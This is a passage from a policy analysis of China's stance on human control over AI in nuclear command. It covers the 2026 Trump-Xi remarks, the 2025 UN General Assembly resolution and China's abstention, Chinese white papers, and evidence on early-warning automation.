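Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes two versions of the agreement. The first is that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. The second is that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

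One of the two versions applies to any military decision, while the other covers only major operations and would leave out a drone choosing a single target. Both call for human involvement, which is weaker than Lima's "control" because a person can be involved in a decision by watching a machine make it. Either version would rule out a machine launching a nuclear strike entirely by itself, since such a strike is a major military operation. However, Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons, and neither version covers who checks a warning.

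China's account contains no such agreement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions AI in one sentence, in which Xi calls on the two countries to coordinate against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xi's wording repeats the general formula. Trump's reported remarks do not mention AI.

Voice of America reported that month that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement Bessent described. According to Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said the two leaders agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", a change of tone since September, but gave no details. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

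Xi may well have said something close to what Bessent reported. That would be consistent with China's existing papers, in which it already calls for human control over weapons. But until Beijing confirms the agreement, it rests solely on the US Treasury secretary's account of a private conversation, and nobody could hold China to it.

Neither president appears to have reaffirmed the Lima sentence in 2026. It is not in China's Shenzhen readout or in its September list of outcomes, which mentions nuclear weapons only in connection with Iran. The press reports of the American statements do not mention it either. China has not disowned the sentence, since CCTV cited it in October as part of the record between the two countries. But the two leaders could easily have repeated it, as they had three summits in seven months.

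### Do such statements matter?

The Lima statement was the first time China said publicly, alongside the United States, that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Other governments can now quote it back to both countries. The statement may also carry some weight inside China. Xi chairs the commission that commands the armed forces, so an officer who proposed letting a machine order a launch would be contradicting a position that Xi took in person.

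Sullivan valued the sentence more as a basis for talks than as a norm, because officials who had agreed on it could go on to discuss what it means, for instance whether it covers early-warning software. So far the record does not support this argument. When the two governments returned to AI in 2026, they set up a general dialogue and an incident channel, and nothing in the published outcomes builds on the nuclear sentence. It is not clear whether the exchange planned for November took place. Sullivan had told reporters that he was not predicting further steps.

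Sceptics reply that neither government gave anything up by making the statement. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* points out that the Biden administration had written an explicit prohibition into a national security memo a month earlier. Sullivan saw no imminent danger of anyone giving AI control of nuclear weapons. Leaders, especially autocrats, have strong reasons of their own to keep launch decisions in their hands. With no means of checking, a government that intended to automate its launches could have affirmed the same sentence, which limits how much the statement can reassure a rival.

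I find the sceptics more persuasive about the decision itself, but their argument doesn't explain why China didn't act earlier. If it gave up nothing by agreeing to the words, it could have offered them in May 2024, when Washington asked, or endorsed the Blueprint that September.

China may have been holding the concession back for a meeting between presidents, where it would earn more credit. GZERO mentions months of reported Chinese resistance to nuclear arms talks, which fits with hard bargaining. China may instead have objected to the longer American wording and agreed once "informing and executing" was removed. If so, Beijing found it easy to promise human control over the decision itself, but not over warning and advice. A year after Lima, China abstained when the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution about AI across the whole of nuclear command.

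## The 2025 UN vote on AI in nuclear command systems

Resolution 80/23 was the General Assembly's first attempt to address the risks of AI in nuclear command, as Klare notes. Mexico began consulting other governments in July 2025 and presented the draft to the First Committee on 30 October. It stressed that the text would cost nothing and create no new body, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript. The United Nations' *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) lists Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta as the other original sponsors. None of the six has nuclear weapons, but other countries once tested them in what are now Kazakhstan and Kiribati.

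### What the Assembly demanded

The main paragraph of the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) calls for "human control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. This is broader than the Lima statement, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Because the paragraph applies to whole systems, it can reasonably be read as covering warning, advice and execution too.

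The resolution is also vague, since the Assembly did not define human control or the systems covered. It does not ban AI from any of the four steps, and it is not binding, even though it uses the word "demands".

The second paragraph urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies stating that their command systems that use AI will stay under human control and oversight and "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". In UN documents, "nuclear-weapon States" usually means the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises: China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States. The Assembly also wants them to put the policies into practice and to tell other governments how they do so, but only voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security".

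The remaining two paragraphs call for common understandings and confidence-building measures, and put the subject on the agenda of the Assembly session that opened in September 2026.

In the preamble, the sponsors warn that AI could distort the information leaders receive and shorten the time they have to respond. They also warn that it could malfunction, be hacked or produce hallucinations (plausible but false outputs). The preamble quotes the Lima statement and urges other governments to make similar declarations, so China was voting on a text that approvingly cited its own commitment.

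### China's abstention and its reasons

The First Committee adopted the draft on 31 October 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The UN General Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions, according to its voting record. China abstained, while the United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against.

The committee also voted separately on two paragraphs. It kept the one about AI's technical failings by 94 votes to 8, with 47 abstentions, and the one about the 2026 agenda by 101 to 7, with 43 abstentions. China abstained on both. No country asked for a separate vote on the demand for human control, so the record does not show whether China would have supported that paragraph by itself.

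China explained its vote the same afternoon. The United Nations' *First Committee, 22nd plenary meeting* (2025), another automatic transcript, records its delegate saying that China supports "people-centered" military AI and has always kept its nuclear weapons safe, reliable and controllable. The delegate saw merit in the draft's aim of reducing nuclear risks, but complained that parts of the text "unduly emphasize" the dangers of military AI and raise sensitive matters such as nuclear command. The delegate also said that the text neglected the legitimate concerns of all parties, "particularly nuclear weapon states".

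The delegate did not repeat the Lima sentence or say that only people should decide to use nuclear weapons. The omission may mean little, because the delegate explained China's votes on several drafts in a few minutes, but other nuclear-armed states did say it.

RSIS (2026) observes that, on the surface, the vote reflects a familiar divide between states with nuclear weapons and those without. China and the other nuclear powers gave overlapping but different explanations for their votes.

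| State | Vote | Main objections | Position on human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Abstained | Too much emphasis on AI's risks; nuclear command is sensitive; nuclear states' concerns neglected | Military AI should be people-centred and nuclear weapons controllable |
| United States, Britain and France | Against | Too little on AI's benefits | People should control, and be involved in, all actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions |
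| Russia | Against | Premature; belongs in wider talks, mainly among nuclear-armed states | States have not agreed what the term means |
| Pakistan | Abstained | Ignores AI risks outside nuclear command, and differences in what states disclose | Only humans should decide on nuclear use |
| India | Abstained | Needs more study; AI could improve nuclear command | Humans would decide on nuclear use |

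China shared the Western complaint about balance and the Russian one about sensitivity, but it was less critical of the resolution. It did not call the resolution premature, as Russia did, or ask for agreed definitions first. The United States, Britain and France voted against the resolution but repeated a broader promise than China offered, accepting human control over warning and advice, at least in principle.

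Pakistan's position was the closest to China's, since both abstained on the resolution as a whole and both raised the sensitivity of nuclear command. But Pakistan voted for the two paragraphs on which China abstained, so a government could dislike the resolution and still accept that AI has technical failings.

Some states without nuclear weapons also wanted a more balanced text. Australia voted in favour but said that the text should have said more about AI's opportunities. Japan abstained for a similar reason, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Egypt voted in favour but regretted that Mexico had given up much of the draft's ambition in search of agreement, and that the nuclear-weapon states had still not supported the text. If Egypt is right, the sponsors had already partly addressed the concerns that China accused them of neglecting.

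*The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, describes the resolution as a step towards reducing risk, but one limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

### What China says about its own nuclear forces

Four days before the Assembly voted, China's State Council Information Office published a white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), which discusses nuclear weapons and military AI in separate chapters.

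In the passage on AI, China says that humans must take ultimate responsibility and that "all relevant weapons systems" must be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". The wording is close to that of its 2021 position paper, and China still does not say which systems are relevant. The reason it gives for human control is new and rather narrow, because it covers a missile that fires without an order but not a launch that a president orders because of a false alarm.

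The passage on nuclear policy does not mention AI. In it, China says it is improving its strategic early warning, command and control, rapid response, force survivability and ability to get missiles past defences. It describes nuclear command as "highly centralized", with units acting strictly on the orders of the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. It also says that strict rules and reliable technology prevent accidental or unauthorised launches during storage, transport and training, but none of the safeguards it describes deals with a mistaken warning.

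China added some detail in April 2026 in its national report to that year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The report says that China's nuclear forces normally keep "a moderate level of alert", that the Commission raises the level when the country is under nuclear threat, and that China will strike back if it "suffers a nuclear attack". Like the white paper, the report does not mention AI in its account of command and alert.

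The word "suffers" and the white paper's phrase "striking only after being attacked" both suggest that China would wait for a nuclear explosion before firing. Both leave room for doubt, because a government could decide that an attack begins when the enemy launches its missiles. China could remove the doubt by saying that it will never fire on warning alone, but neither passage says this.

### Transparency about intentions

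China's reluctance to discuss nuclear command fits its broader position on transparency. In the white paper, China argues that "transparency in intentions and policies is of the most practical significance" and presents its no-first-use promise as the most practical measure of that kind. It says states should decide voluntarily what else to reveal, according to their own security situation. In the April report, China adds that disclosing sensitive information can harm nuclear security and that "inappropriate transparency" can undermine strategic stability.

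A serious argument for this is that a country with a small nuclear force relies partly on its enemies not knowing exactly where its missiles are or how its orders travel. If a stronger rival learned those details, it might think it could destroy the force in a first strike. Details of warning software would be especially useful to an attacker, who could try to blind or deceive it. The United States has many more warheads and can more safely reveal information about them.

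The weakness of China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first is that a government can change its intentions quickly and unnoticed, whereas building forces takes years. Other states therefore want evidence that doesn't depend on trust. At the First Committee, the United States accused China of expanding its arsenal "rapidly and opaquely", and the promise does little to address that accusation.

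China's abstention is also hard to reconcile with its view of transparency. China says it prefers transparency about intentions and policies, and a published statement that people will control AI in nuclear command would provide that. China could object to explaining how it carries out the policy, but the resolution makes that explanation voluntary and allows exceptions for national security.

### Evidence about practice

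Outside evidence suggests that China is shortening the time between detecting an attack and being able to respond. In its annual report on China's military, published in December 2025, the US Defense Department judged that China had probably made progress in 2024 on "early warning counterstrike", which resembles launch on warning. It said Chinese infrared satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch, and a command centre can receive the alert within three to four minutes.

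A missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between the United States and China. Officers would have to use part of that time to confirm the alarm, reach the leadership, present the options and send orders, so every minute that software saves would be valuable. China therefore has a motive to automate warning and advice, as does any country that wants to be able to launch on warning.

However, a motive to use AI is not evidence that China uses it. Engineers can build a fast warning network with conventional software, so a rapid alert does not show that AI produced it. The Pentagon cannot publish most of the intelligence behind its judgements, and it has an institutional interest in taking Chinese capabilities seriously. Even if it is right about the capability, Chinese leaders may not plan to launch before an incoming strike lands. Early warning would also help a country that intended to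 absorb the first strike, since it could move its mobile missiles and protect its leaders.

Researchers have looked for further clues in Chinese military writing. Lora Saalman's *Fear of false negatives* (2018), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argued that Chinese analysts worry about failing to notice an attack, whereas Western discussion of nuclear accidents concentrates on false alarms. A military with that fear might welcome AI that picks up faint signals, even if it also raised more false alarms.

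Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. He found defence experts who doubted that their armed forces had the data, communications networks and testing that military AI needs. An officer with those doubts would hesitate to rely on AI for warning of a nuclear attack.

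This literature is weak evidence of what China does. The people who publish in journals seldom run the nuclear forces, and they often write about what AI might do or what other countries are doing. Both studies also predate the latest AI systems, so doubts about reliability may have faded since. None of this public evidence establishes whether China uses AI in nuclear warning or command today.

### Two readings of the abstention

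One reading is that China abstained because a promise covering the whole nuclear command system might limit something it wants to build. At Lima a year earlier, it had accepted human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Its weapons papers leave out most software for warning and advice, and it is investing in early warning and rapid response. China also has less experience than the United States or Russia of running an early-warning network, so it may have more to gain from automating one.

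The other reading is that China abstained because of its long resistance to nuclear transparency, not to protect a plan for automation. The Communist Party insists on commanding every nuclear unit from the centre, so it has little reason to let a machine start a war or to let officers blame one for their own decisions. The day before the vote, China's delegate objected to transparency provisions in a separate Japanese draft that had nothing to do with AI in nuclear command. China could also have voted against the resolution, as four other nuclear powers did, if it had wanted to protect a plan for automation.

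Party control is a stronger reason to expect a human to make the launch decision than to expect humans to carry out the earlier steps. A leader who makes the decision personally still depends on what the warning system reports, and one who distrusts subordinates may prefer a sensor to an officer's judgement. The Soviet Union was also a centralised party state, and in the 1980s it deployed Perimeter, a partly automated system for passing on launch orders if a nuclear strike had killed its leaders. Perimeter reportedly kept a small crew in a bunker to make the final choice. Central control made Soviet leaders want to keep people involved, but it also led them to automate part of the system because they feared losing the central leadership.

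China appears to have objected to more than disclosure. In its explanation, it complained that the text exaggerated the risks of military AI, which is a disagreement about the technology. It also abstained on the paragraph about malfunctions and hallucinations, which does not require states to disclose anything.

That abstention is suggestive but not conclusive. Switzerland also abstained on the paragraph, although it voted for the resolution and has no nuclear forces to protect. It thought the wording confused general computer failures with problems specific to AI, and might overstate the danger by implying that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident. China may have had similar doubts.

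Under both readings, Chinese leaders intend to make the decision themselves. The readings differ over whether China wants the freedom to automate the steps before that decision. The first has somewhat more support, mainly because China disputed the risks as well as the disclosure, but it is still an inference from a short statement and an abstention.
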